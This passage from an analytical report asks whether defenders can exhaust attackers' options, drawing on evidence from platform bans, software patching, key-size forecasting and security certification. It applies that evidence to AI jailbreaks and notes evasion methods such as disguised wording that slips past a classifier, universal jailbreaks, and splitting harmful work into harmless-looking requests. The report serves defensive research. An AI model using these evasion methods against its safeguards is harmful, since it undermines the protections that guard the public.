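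Some supporters tried smaller services. A move to the messaging app TamTam failed, according to ISD's *Neo-Nazi accelerationists seek new digital refuge amid looming Telegram crackdown*. IS supporters also had their own server for the chat software Rocket.Chat, which no company could moderate. Bolpagni and Fisher (2026), in *Navigating Beyond the Digital Safe Haven*, studied almost 90,000 links that 678 users shared there between December 2018 and October 2024. Telegram was the most common outside destination. The server is hard to find and join, and its users complained that they couldn't broadcast from it as they could from Telegram. But it has been online almost continuously, and supporters use it to launch campaigns on other platforms.

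Bolpagni and Fisher argue that spreading over many platforms has made the jihadist network more resilient. RUSI's *Mapping the Jihadist Information Ecosystem* also found jihadist content widely accessible on mainstream social media in 2019. Both are consistent with the fall in followers on Twitter. The removals took away much of IS's easy access to the public, but its committed supporters kept a place to organise. That is a real gain if the main danger is recruitment, but a much smaller one if it is what the committed supporters do together.

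### How often crime moves elsewhere

Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of measures that make a particular crime harder, such as tighter security at cash machines. They looked for displacement, the common assumption that criminals who can't commit one crime will commit another. They also looked for the opposite, diffusion of benefits, in which crime falls even where nobody added protection. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down their results.

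| What offenders might change | Times examined | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of crime | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |
| All | 572 | 26% | 27% |

Displacement is therefore common but far from universal. In the thirteen studies that allowed a comparison of overall effects, less crime moved to another place, on average, than was prevented. The percentages are only a rough guide. Evaluators can miss displacement if offenders move to another district or to a crime that people seldom report. The reviewers may also have overcounted displacement, because they included any evidence "consistent with" it.

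Offenders are more likely to move elsewhere if they are committed or want money, and if they know of a similar opportunity nearby. If a local supermarket improves its security, a casual shoplifter probably won't travel to a distant one. Online audiences seem to behave like the casual shoplifter. In autumn 2024, after Telegram announced that it would cooperate with police, many neo-Nazi groups began moving to another platform, according to ISD's *Telegram’s legal changes prompt migration of neo-Nazi accelerationist groups* (2024). One group had more than 13,000 subscribers on Telegram but nearly 1,000 on the new platform soon after the move began. It lost most of its reach at first, though more subscribers may have followed later.

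These studies are a weak basis for optimism about AI misuse. Most of the evidence comes from physical places, where moving takes time and unfamiliar areas are risky, but a user refused by one AI model can try another within minutes. Only 49 of the 572 examinations looked for a change of method, which is what a jailbreaker needs after a patch.

### Language models on both sides

*AI Now Creates 51% of Spam* (Shein, 2025) reports that AI now writes about half of all spam, citing a study by the security company Barracuda and two universities. The study's lead author told Columbia Engineering that attackers mostly use AI to improve their wording, not to change their strategy. Asaf Cidon, a co-author, isn't worried as long as AI-generated spam remains text.

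That may be too relaxed, because better text can make an old strategy much more effective. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* describes an experiment with 7,700 people. A program searched the web for information about each person and had a language model write a phishing email tailored to that person. These emails got almost three times as many clicks as generic phishing emails, at minimal cost.

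Unlike phishers, people who write for the public risk confusing their readers when they disguise words to fool a filter. Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026) measured this trade-off in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*. They disguised one to five words in each of 20 false statements about COVID-19, in seven ways. Language models then tried to detect the misinformation and recover the original words.

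With GPT-4o-mini as the detector, replacing an average of 2.7 words with code words hid half the statements. But after a single replacement, the model could recover the original word only 40% of the time. With phonetic spellings, most of the words stayed recognisable even when five had changed. Still, based on the fitted curve, hiding half the statements this way required changing slightly more than five words.

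This study used language models in place of human readers, and people in a close community may understand code words that outsiders don't. The trade-off also protects AI models less than social networks. Only the model has to decode a jailbreaker's disguised request, so the request can be unreadable to everyone else. If the model can decode disguises that the classifier guarding it can't, the attacker may not have to give up anything.

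Platforms use AI for moderation too. JawaPos' *Meta Kerahkan AI untuk Berburu Penipu Digital* (2026) reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, used it to remove 120 million fake accounts in five months. This number can rise either because detection improves or because scammers create more accounts, so it can't show whether attackers are weakening. User complaints are a better measure. Meta says AI has cut complaints about fake celebrity accounts by up to 80%, according to the newspaper Punjabi Jagran (2026), though 80% may be only the best result.

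Meta also says that its wrong moderation decisions have fallen by more than 60%. A month before that report, *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) described users who lost their accounts by mistake and often could appeal only to another AI system. Both could be accurate, because a service with billions of users can make far fewer mistakes than before and still make many.

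### When removal wore attackers down

Twitter could wear down IS supporters by suspending their accounts because the supporters needed an audience. They could open a new account in minutes but could not regain their followers as quickly, and eventually the effort was no longer worth it for most of them. Spammers don't need followers, so they lose little when a platform removes an account, unless the account has to survive for a while before it earns back what they spent on it, as with Facebook's fake accounts.

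The platforms also had to keep up the removals. ICSR attributes the short lives of the 2019 channels to sustained pressure, and recommends combining removals with police work offline. Meta has begun to do this against scammers. In October 2026 it joined 14 other technology companies and police from ten countries in an operation against West African networks, according to Meta's *Leading Tech Companies Join Global Law Enforcement in Major Crackdown* (2026). In December, Meta (2026) reported that it had worked with police over three months to remove more than 1.8 million accounts it suspected of sextortion (blackmail over intimate images). It's too early to know how many of these scammers will return.

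Abuse can grow again when a platform relaxes its rules. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that hateful comments on Facebook have quadrupled since 2025. The figure comes from a campaign group, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, and the rule change may not have caused the rise. But we would expect such a rise if enforcement had been limiting what people posted without changing what they wanted to post.

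A developer of AI models can also keep banning users, but someone who wants help with a weapon needs no audience and can use an answer just as well if it comes through a throwaway account. Bans would hinder such a person more if accounts were hard to replace, for example because the developer checked users' identities, as Anthropic has proposed for its models' strongest biological capabilities. Without such checks, a banned user is in much the same position as the IS supporters who made 50 new accounts in an evening and expected to lose them the next day.

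## Whether fixing software flaws leaves fewer to find

When a software company fixes a flaw, nobody can use it against people who have installed the fix, whereas a spammer whose account is deleted can open another. If a program starts with a limited number of flaws and fixes add no new ones, attackers must eventually have less to work with, however skilled they become. Software is therefore the most favourable test of the assumption that each patch removes a weakness and adds none.

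### How failures become rarer in ordinary testing

Engineers call this kind of improvement reliability growth. A program crashes, its developers remove the fault, and the next crash takes longer to arrive because fewer faults remain. In a simple version, the Goel-Okumoto model, testers find flaws at a rate proportional to the number left. The expected rate at time t is

N b e^(−bt)

where N is the number of flaws at the start and b measures how easily testers find each one. With 100 flaws and a b of 0.5 per year, testers find about 39 in the first year, 24 in the second and 14 in the third.

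The model assumes that testers search equally hard throughout. If they work four times as hard in the third year, they find 32 of the remaining 37 flaws. The yearly count rises from 24 to 32 even though the program is safer than before. The number of flaws found is therefore difficult to interpret unless we know how hard people looked.

Security flaws may also be harder to exhaust than ordinary faults. Customers run into many ordinary faults during normal use and report them, but usually only someone looking for a security flaw will find one.

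### One attacker against a large defender

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), used the same kind of model to argue that attackers have a large advantage. Suppose a program has a million bugs, and a tester would need a billion hours on average to find any particular one. An attacker tests for 1,000 hours a year, and a defender with a large staff tests for 10 million. The expected numbers of bugs they find in a year are:

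- attacker: 1,000,000 × 1,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 1
- defender: 1,000,000 × 10,000,000 / 1,000,000,000 = 10,000

The defender has found 10,000 of the million bugs, so the chance that these include the attacker's bug is only 1%. (The paper gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, which don't follow from its inputs.) Fixing the 10,000 bugs hardly slows the attacker either. After ten years of fixing bugs at this rate, about 905,000 remain, and the attacker still finds 0.9 a year.

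Anderson considers several ways the defender might do better. Perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security, but the attacker would then need about 100 helpers, still far less effort than the defender makes. One fix might remove many bugs at once. For example, a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a working program) might rule out a whole type of mistake. Or developers could make the security-critical part of the program small enough to find every bug in it, though Anderson doubted that the market would reward them for this.

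The example also treats every bug as equally hard to find. If some are much easier than others, the attacker and the defender will tend to find the same ones, and the defender's chance will be better than 1%.

### Did old flaws run out?

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla searched a US government index of software flaws for reliability growth, meaning a decline in the rate at which people find flaws. Four programs, including Windows NT 4.0 and a version of Red Hat Linux, had between 39 and 111 recorded flaws each, and none showed a significant decline. Rescorla then grouped flaws by the year they entered the software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline.

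Rescorla points out that if there is no reliability growth, the projected number of flaws is "effectively infinite". But a study this small could easily miss a slow decline, and Rescorla claimed only that the data could not rule out a constant rate.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine* (2006), had better data on one system, OpenBSD, an operating system whose developers give security unusually high priority. They used its public record of code changes to work out when each flaw entered the code. People reported 140 flaws over seven and a half years, and 87 of these were already in the version from May 1998. Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second.

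The old flaws did become scarcer, but slowly. Their median lifetime was at least 2.6 years. Ozment and Schechter's model estimated that people had found 67.6% of them by the end of the study, which would leave about 42. *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005) had estimated a faster decline that began sooner, but a note added later to that paper defers to Ozment and Schechter's larger study.

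Shi, Zou and colleagues, in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 and added nine years of data on the Firefox browser. The number of known flaws per line of code generally fell over time in both. But new code was not reliably safer than older code had been when it was new. The most recent versions may also look safer than they are, because flaws often take years to find.

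None of these studies could measure how hard people searched. Reports of old OpenBSD flaws might have fallen because researchers lost interest in old code. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, examined 292 reports of flaws in Mozilla's software and found that the number of people writing security fixes rose and fell in proportion to the number of fixes. Mozilla may have needed more people because there were more flaws to fix, or it may have fixed more flaws because it had more people. If staffing determined the number of fixes, a fall in fixes could mean only that a project had fewer staff.

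### The quiet months after a release

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) found that the first flaw in a software release usually took longer to find than the second. The study covered 700 releases of 38 popular products and compared the time from release to the first publicly reported exploitable flaw with the time from that flaw to the next. The first interval was longer in 62% of releases. It would have been longer in about half if flaws were found at a steady rate, and in fewer than half if the easiest flaws were found first, which would make new software most dangerous just after release. The median wait for the first flaw was 110 days, and the median ratio of the first interval to the second was 1.54.

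Clark and colleagues attribute this quiet period to attackers needing time to learn how a program works. Of the first flaws found, 77% also affected earlier versions, so they can't have been very easy to find. When the first flaw came from old code, which attackers had already had time to study, the quiet period was also shorter relative to the wait for the next flaw. The 700 releases share much of their code and many of their flaws, so they are weaker evidence than 700 separate programs would be.

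The number of flaws found in Windows XP rose even though its maker kept patching it. People found 28 in its first year and 119 in a year when it had been on sale for about six years. By then more people knew the code well and had better tools, though the code itself had probably not become worse.

An AI developer who tests a model before release, or judges its safeguards by their first three months, may be measuring a similar quiet period. Testers can't know the new safeguards as well as attackers will after a year. The quiet period may be very short if old attack techniques still work, as they did on DeepSeek's new model.

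### Flaws that came back after a patch

Patches can also fail to remove the weakness. Zero-days are flaws that attackers exploit before a fix exists. Maddie Stone of Project Zero, a Google team that looks for security flaws, counted 18 that came to light in the first half of 2022 (Stone, 2022). At least nine were variants of flaws that developers had already patched, and four of those were variants of zero-days from the year before.

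Some patches had blocked only the route an attacker took and left the underlying mistake in place, so attackers reached it by another route. In other cases, a later change to the program undid the fix. In a separate article, Stone traces a flaw in Apple's Safari browser that developers fixed in 2013 and reintroduced in 2016. Attackers were exploiting it in 2022.

Eighteen cases is a small sample, and it includes only attacks that somebody detected. Defenders may find variants easier to recognise, which would make them look more common than they are. Even so, the pattern fits poorly with Anderson's model, in which each bug is separate and finding one doesn't help find the next. Real flaws come in groups, so a thorough fix can remove a whole group, but a narrow one may show attackers where to look for the rest.

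Stone recommends that developers find the root cause of each flaw, search for similar ones and check the patch against both. The aim is to force attackers to start from scratch every time. This work takes longer than blocking the known attack, and users remain exposed in the meantime.

Users may also remain exposed after the fix is ready. Beer (2022), also of Project Zero, describes flaws in a graphics chip. The chip's designer had fixed them, but the fixes had not reached phones from Google, Samsung and others. The developer of a hosted AI model has an advantage here because it can update the model for all users at once.

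### More than 100,000 flaws in a year

AI has greatly expanded the search for flaws. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of publicly disclosed flaws for 2026 passed 100,000 on November 13, more than double the total for 2025. Microsoft fixed 622 in a single monthly update in July, and Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Anthropic's Mythos had found.

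These figures measure how many flaws people are finding, not how many remain. In the Goel-Okumoto example, the count rose when testers worked harder, even though few flaws were left. The same rise would occur if the number of flaws were unlimited.

Kovacs (2026), in *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery*, reports that the flaws AI finds are more likely than others to let an attacker run code on someone else's computer, so they are not trivial ones that earlier researchers ignored. The analysis behind his report, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), concludes that AI is also measurably changing how quickly attackers exploit flaws.

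A patch can help attackers exploit the flaw it fixes, because comparing the old program with the new one shows what the developer changed. Suppose an organisation takes 30 days to install a patch and attackers take 20 days to turn it into a working attack. The organisation is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, it is exposed for 29 days. Nobody seems to have published a good measurement of how far AI has shortened this time, but some organisations already act as if they can't patch fast enough. EconoTimes' *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (2026) describes operators in Europe and elsewhere who took websites offline in October because of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use.

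Rescorla's paper gives a way to decide whether publishing a flaw with its fix is worthwhile. If p is the chance that an attacker would otherwise find the flaw, publication reduces the expected damage only if

p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub

C_priv is the damage attackers do while only they know about the flaw, and C_pub is the damage after everyone knows. If these are 25 and 100, p must be above 80%. In Anderson's example, where attackers and defenders seldom find the same bug, p would be too low for most flaws. AI could raise p a great deal, because attackers and defenders who run similar models on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws. But faster attacks after publication increase C_pub, which raises the threshold p must exceed.

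Rushing to patch software can also break things. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase, the Federal Aviation Administration and the National Security Agency within about a week. Hendrix and Faler take these outages as a sign that this is happening, but the evidence is weak because they don't trace any of them to a particular patch.

Even the suspicion gives administrators a reason to test patches for longer before installing them, which gives attackers more time. However, the large number of flaws discovered has not necessarily led to a large number of successful attacks. Hendrix and Faler note that the security company Dataminr questions whether the feared surge in breaches is happening.

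### Could AI find nearly all the flaws?

In Anderson's example, defenders do much better if they can search enough. Suppose AI multiplies the defender's testing by 1,000, to 10 billion hours a year. Each bug then has an e^(−10) chance of going unfound all year, so only about 45 of the million remain. An attacker whose testing also grew by a factor of 1,000 would find about one of these every 22 years. But an attacker who got the same tools before the defender had fixed anything would find about 1,000 bugs in a year.

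If attackers and defenders get equally better at finding bugs, the defender can therefore benefit more, provided the defender searches first and users install the fixes. This is the best argument that AI will eventually make software safer. It holds only if the code stays the same and the tools can find every kind of bug.

Neither condition holds for Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers. Slashdot's *AI Makes Linux 7.4 Merge Window the Largest in Kernel History* (2026) reports that developers made a record 19,671 changes for the latest version of the kernel, the core of Linux, which now has 41.6 million lines of code. If new code added 10,000 bugs a year to the program in Anderson's example, an attacker with a million hours could find about ten of them before the defender's next search.

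The tools for finding flaws are also limited. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and the current AI model can find 60 of them. Once those 60 are fixed, the model will find no more and the program will look clean. A better model may then find another 30. Fixing every flaw that one generation of tools can find therefore helps only until attackers have the next generation.

There are some early signs of exhaustion in this narrower sense. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* describes maintainers "completely overwhelmed" by the flaws AI was finding. In August 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, called the unusually large batches of fixes a "new normal", according to TechRadar's *Linus Torvalds says 'huge' Linux kernel updates are now the status quo*. Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026) reports that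 by November he thought the worst might be over. AI had also begun to write fixes, and in one part of the kernel these outnumbered bug reports, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*.

This is one informed person's impression of one project over three months, and many of the fixes are for ordinary bugs. A better test would be to freeze a version of the kernel, have today's best model search it for flaws until it finds no more, and then have the next model search the same version. If the next model also found very little, the flaws would be running out.

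### Are jailbreaks a finite stock?

A software flaw is usually a definite mistake, such as a missing check, that a developer can correct without taking anything away from legitimate users. A jailbreak often has no single mistake behind it. The model decides whether to help based on the wording of a request, which people can vary endlessly. Patching a jailbreak may also make the model refuse harmless requests more often, as happened with the new classifier on Fable 5.

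AI models also change more than OpenBSD did. At least 61% of its code was the same after seven and a half years, so fixes to that code remained useful. Developers replace or retrain AI models every few months, and nobody can identify the part of a new model that still contains an old fix.

An endless supply of prompts doesn't imply an endless supply of weaknesses, because thousands of prompts may exploit the same gap in a model's training, just as many attacks can exploit one software flaw. Anthropic's observation that many jailbreaks relied on overlapping weaknesses supports this view, as does the fall in the number of 0DIN's catalogued jailbreaks that worked on successive Claude models. However, the UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested. This could mean that the supply of weaknesses is endless, or that it is finite but no developer has yet come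 close to exhausting it.

Developers could learn more by measuring how much independent searches overlap. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking a catch, releasing it and counting the marked fish in a second catch. If two red teams find n₁ and n₂ weaknesses in the same version of a model, and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

If two teams each find 12 weaknesses and eight are the same, the estimated total is 18, and the developer may be able to fix nearly all of them. If only one is the same, the estimate is 144. The developer would need a rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same weakness, such as when one narrow patch stops both. The teams should also use different methods, because teams that think alike will find the same weaknesses and make the estimate too low.

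The developer could also record how many hours each new jailbreak takes to find while the testers' skill and tools stay the same. If the stock of jailbreaks is finite, the hours should rise as patches accumulate. If the supply is open-ended, the hours should stay level unless the patches make jailbreaking harder in general. The 40-fold increase the Institute measured between two models is encouraging, but because the models are different systems, the increase could come from a shrinking stock or a better design.

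Even if a model has a finite number of weaknesses, fixing them only gradually makes the next one harder to find. Suppose a model has ten weaknesses and a tester would need 500 hours on average to find any particular one. The first weakness takes about 50 hours to find. After the developer has fixed five, the next one takes about 100. If the number of people searching has doubled in the meantime, new jailbreaks appear as often as they did before the first patch.

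## Security standards that plan for stronger attackers

Cryptographers, nuclear regulators and the organisations that certify secure products all have to state how strong an attacker they expect. Cryptographers can use a formula to forecast how much stronger attackers will become. Nuclear regulators and product certifiers describe today's attacker and revise the description when threats change, so their protection depends on how promptly they revise it.

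### A key size for every year

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key, a secret number, can read it. A 56-bit key has 2⁵⁶ possible values, about 72 quadrillion, and each extra bit doubles the number an attacker may have to try. In *Selecting Cryptographic Key Sizes*, Lenstra and Verheul (2001) worked out how many bits a key needs to stay safe until a given year.

They start from the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher introduced in 1977 with a 56-bit key, and assume that it was good enough for businesses until 1982. They then assume that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every 18 months and that attackers' budgets double every ten years, as the US economy had done. For year y, this gives

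bits needed = 56 + (y − 1982)(12/18 + 1/10)

For 2026 the result is 56 + 44 × 0.767, or about 90 bits. An attacker in 2026 can try about 14 billion times as many keys as one in 1982, and the 34 extra bits make up for that.

The year in the formula is the year when the message no longer needs to be secret, because an attacker can store an encrypted message and try to break it later. A message sent in 2026 that must stay secret for 20 years needs a 106-bit key.

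Lenstra and Verheul could compare their assumption about computing power with real designs for DES-cracking machines. Applied to a 1980 design, the assumption implies that a $1 million machine built in 1993 would find a key in about six hours. An engineer's detailed design from that year needed 3.5 hours. For a $130,000 machine in 1998, the assumption implies 4.6 hours, but the machine actually built took 112 hours. That 24-fold error amounts to fewer than five bits of key length, or about six years on the formula's schedule.

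Lenstra and Verheul assume that secret work is many years ahead of public work, so they don't base their forecast on the largest key that anyone has publicly broken. After the engineer presented the 1993 design at a conference, somebody offered him a similar machine, already five years old, for 85% of the price. A developer who judges a model's safeguards by the jailbreaks posted online may likewise miss the ones that attackers have kept secret.

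### Allowing for better mathematics

Attackers also find better methods. RSA, a widely used encryption system, relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that were multiplied to produce a very large number. Over the 25 years before Lenstra and Verheul's paper, new factoring methods had helped attackers about as much as faster computers had. Lenstra and Verheul therefore assumed that better methods would halve the effort of breaking an RSA key every 18 months, in addition to the growth in computing power. From 1999 to 2026, that would be 18 halvings, reducing the effort by a factor of about 262,000.

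| Safe until | Ordinary secret key | RSA key |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1982 | 56 bits | 417 bits |
| 2002 | 72 bits | 1,028 bits |
| 2026 | 90 bits | 2,236 bits |
| 2046 | 106 bits | 3,700 bits |

To check the rate, they repeated the calculation starting from factoring records from 1988 and 1994 instead of the 512-bit number factored in 1999. The recommended sizes barely changed.

The formula can account for much faster progress if that progress is steady. Suppose AI doubled the pace of mathematical progress from 2026 onwards, so that the effort needed to break a key halved every nine months. An RSA key meant to last until 2036 would then need about 3,265 bits instead of 2,912, an increase of 12%.

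Lenstra and Verheul warn that a sudden discovery, "a single bright idea", could make a system useless at any key size. This happened in the 1980s to a popular family of ciphers based on the knapsack problem, and later to a special type of elliptic curve, a mathematical object used in some newer systems. Attackers had made little progress against ordinary elliptic curves, and for these the recommended key size for 2026 is 170 bits if the user expects no progress, or 205 bits if the user expects progress like that against RSA. For ordinary secret keys, Lenstra and Verheul make no allowance for progress, and assume that people will stop using any cipher with a known shortcut.

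Some official minimums are stricter than the forecast, and others are looser. *Cryptographic Key Length Recommendation* (Giry, 2020) lists a minimum of 112 bits for ordinary keys in the United States until 2030, and 128 bits in France and Germany. By the formula, 112 bits would last until 2055 and 128 until 2075. But the US minimum for RSA is 2,048 bits, which the formula considered adequate only through 2022. Lenstra and Verheul deliberately erred towards longer keys, so 2,048 bits isn't necessarily unsafe.

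Users hardly notice a generous safety margin on ordinary keys. Searching for a 128-bit key takes 275 billion times as much work as searching for a 90-bit one. Developers of AI models face a harder tradeoff, because a wider safety margin on a classifier blocks more legitimate requests.

A long key doesn't protect a system that attackers can break into another way. Lenstra and Verheul say that nearly all the failures they know of came from badly designed systems or weak passwords. Many networks let users choose a 14-character password but split it into two halves and encrypted each separately. With 62 possible characters, searching the halves one at a time took nearly two trillion times less work than searching for the whole password. The contractors who used Claude without its classifiers could similarly bypass a strong defence.

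### Retirement dates for RSA

Lenstra and Verheul left quantum computers out of their forecast because nobody knew whether anyone could build them. A large enough quantum computer would break RSA and elliptic-curve systems, and somewhat longer keys would not help. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is therefore replacing these systems with post-quantum cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that should be hard for quantum computers too.

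*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan in October. According to Ivezic's *NIST IR 8547 Final* (2026), NIST will deprecate RSA and elliptic-curve keys of every approved size after 2030, discouraging their use without yet forbidding it. NIST will disallow them after 2035, EconoTimes reports in *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026).

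The most sensitive federal systems have less time. A presidential order of June 2026 requires them to change how they agree on secret keys by 2030 and how they sign documents by 2031. The order probably puts key agreement first because spies can collect encrypted messages now and read them later. An agency that uses RSA in 2030 to protect a secret that must last 15 years is assuming that nobody will have a quantum computer able to break RSA before 2045. A forged signature, however, is useful only if people still trust that kind of signature once the forger has such a computer.

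These dates are policy choices, because quantum computers have no long record of breaking keys from which to project a trend. The dates also change, and in March 2026 Google brought its recommended deadline forward to 2029 (Sabin, 2026, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*).

### What AI found in 2026

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind two of NIST's post-quantum standards. Both rely on lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) with extra structure that makes the standards more efficient. The attack exploits that structure and requires a quantum computer.

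Anthropic had shown the results two weeks earlier to outside cryptographers in the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG). According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations even against the smallest keys in the standards. Older attacks need far fewer operations and are still far beyond anyone's reach. The new attack gains its advantage as each structured part of the lattice gets bigger, but the standards keep the parts the same size and add more.

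This was therefore not a break, but CIRG expects people to improve the attack soon and doesn't know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. It also mentions separate attacks that run on ordinary computers and target structured lattices. These are based on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain hard problems must take to solve. Lenstra and Verheul estimated the rate of mathematical progress from decades of work by human researchers, so their estimate may be a poor guide to the next decade.

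CIRG still recommends moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer would break the older systems far more easily. It also suggests hybrids, which combine systems based on different mathematics so that an attacker has to break both. If each system had a 1 in 20 chance of failing by 2040 and the failures were independent, the chance of both failing would be 1 in 400. The real chance is probably higher, since an AI model good enough at mathematics to break one may also be able to break the other.

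Two days later, the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US government bodies said that several AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption, and suggested 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap where they can't yet change. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that those operators already faced a January 1 deadline under the NSA's own rules. The agency also wants them to be able to swap algorithms quickly, which it calls cryptographic agility. That is a sensible response to unpredictable discoveries, but it is expensive where the algorithm is built into hardware.

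The government has not said which systems the discoveries affect. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that this silence causes panic, and cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the companies shut down their AI cryptography research. Soghoian thinks telling them to stop is unwise and won't work. A shutdown would also make forecasting harder, because updating the allowance for better mathematics requires the information CIRG wants AI companies to report: which systems they attacked, how much effort they spent and which systems withstood the attacks.

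### The attacker a nuclear plant must repel

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) writes an official description, called the design basis threat, of the people who might try to sabotage a nuclear site or steal its material. The site's operator must be able to defend against them "with high assurance". The description has been part of the regulations since 1979. The NRC doesn't forecast how attackers will change, but it reviews the description regularly.

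After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC did not order operating plants to prepare for a revised threat until April 2003. In 2005 Congress gave it 12 factors to consider, according to beSpacific's *NRC Approves Final Rule Amending Security Requirements*. The permanent rule followed in 2007. NRC's *Commission Voting Record* (2007) shows that four of the five commissioners approved it and the fifth, Jaczko, disapproved of part of it.

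The new rule assumed attackers who could work in several teams and enter from several directions, according to the Congressional Research Service (2012). They were also "willing to kill or be killed", and could arrive by boat or attack over the internet. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* reports that the rule left out attacks by air, although the attackers of 2001 had used aircraft. The advocacy group Public Citizen (2007) challenged the rule in court.

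Critics have also argued that the description was shaped by cost, to match an attacker that a plant's private guards could repel. Outsiders can't easily check this, because the published rule describes the attacker only in general terms. A regulator has a case for limiting what a company must defend against, since no power plant can maintain an army, but it should state any limit based on cost separately from its description of the attacker. If it describes a weaker attacker instead, readers may mistake a budget decision for an assessment of what terrorists can do.

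At least once every three years, a mock attack force tries to get into each plant's vital area and simulate damage to key safety equipment. Because these exercises test whether the guards can stop the attacker in the description, they can't test whether real attackers have become stronger than that.

The design basis threat also has no expiry date. RSA will lose NIST's approval after 2035 unless somebody changes the plan, but an outdated design basis threat stays in force until the NRC acts. Its main advantage over the weakening-adversary assumption is that people can read it, so in 2007 anyone could see that it left out aircraft and could object to the omission.

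### Scoring attacks on certified products

Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as smartcards, the chip cards people use for payment and identification. Evaluators look for ways to attack the product and give each attack points for the time, expertise, knowledge of the product, access and equipment it requires. An attack with more points requires a stronger attacker.

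GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body for secure devices, compares the general method with the one for smartcards. The smartcard method adds a score for finding an attack to a score for repeating it. The table shows the range of points for three of the factors.

| Factor | General method | Smartcard: finding the attack | Smartcard: repeating it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time | 1 to 19 | 1 to 6 | 3 to 10 |
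| Expertise | 0 to 8 | 0 to 7 | 0 to 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 to 11 | 0 to 9 | 0 to 5 |

The distinction between finding an attack and repeating it matters because one person can find an attack and publish a script for everyone else, as the Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2020) points out. Suppose a team of experts with the most closely guarded design documents needs more than four months to find an attack, but any layman can then repeat it in less than a day. Finding it scores 22 points (6 for time, 7 for expertise and 9 for knowledge of the design) and repeating it scores 3, for a total of 25. If the team publishes its method, finding the attack takes a layman no time and no secret knowledge, so a new assessment could give that step 1 point, and the total would drop to 4 even though the card hasn't changed.

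A certificate describes how well a product resisted the attacks evaluators could carry out at the time, so it becomes less reliable as attacks improve. The certifier can reassess the product, but the vendor has to request and pay for this. Vendors have little reason to do so, because they might lose the certificate. An expiry date corrects that incentive, because a vendor who does nothing will lose the certificate when it expires.

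The scoring rules need updating too. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, issued a version of its scoring guide for certain hardware devices in August 2023 and another, *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), 18 months later. A new guide or an expired certificate doesn't change the products people already own. GlobalPlatform notes that smartcards are often difficult or impossible to update, so a weak card may stay in use until its issuer replaces it.

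Certification has also failed to cover some realistic attacks. One set of requirements assumed that every system a product communicated with was under the same management and followed the same security policy. A product could meet those requirements and still be unsafe on the internet, where neither assumption holds. GlobalPlatform adds that the scoring doesn't really account for attacks made up of several parts. Trajectory Labs staff used that kind of attack on Fable 5.1 by splitting the work into harmless-looking requests.

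### Decades of data and a few years of data

Lenstra and Verheul could forecast attackers' computing power and mathematics because people had measured both for decades. Researchers have measured how hard it is to jailbreak AI models for only a few years, and most of their measurements aren't comparable with each other.

The UK AI Security Institute found that one jailbreak took 40 times as long as another, on a model released six months later. If the same growth continued for another year, the time would rise from seven hours to 11,200, or more than five years of full-time work. Developers should not rely on that growth, but they have no better evidence for assuming that the figure will stay at seven hours.

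The two models were also different targets. A DES key was the same length in 1998 as in 1977, so it became cheaper to break only because attackers improved. When a developer replaces a model and its safeguards every few months, the time needed for a jailbreak depends on the target as well as the attackers, so the measured time can rise even while attackers improve a great deal.

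## How to put growing attackers into a safety case

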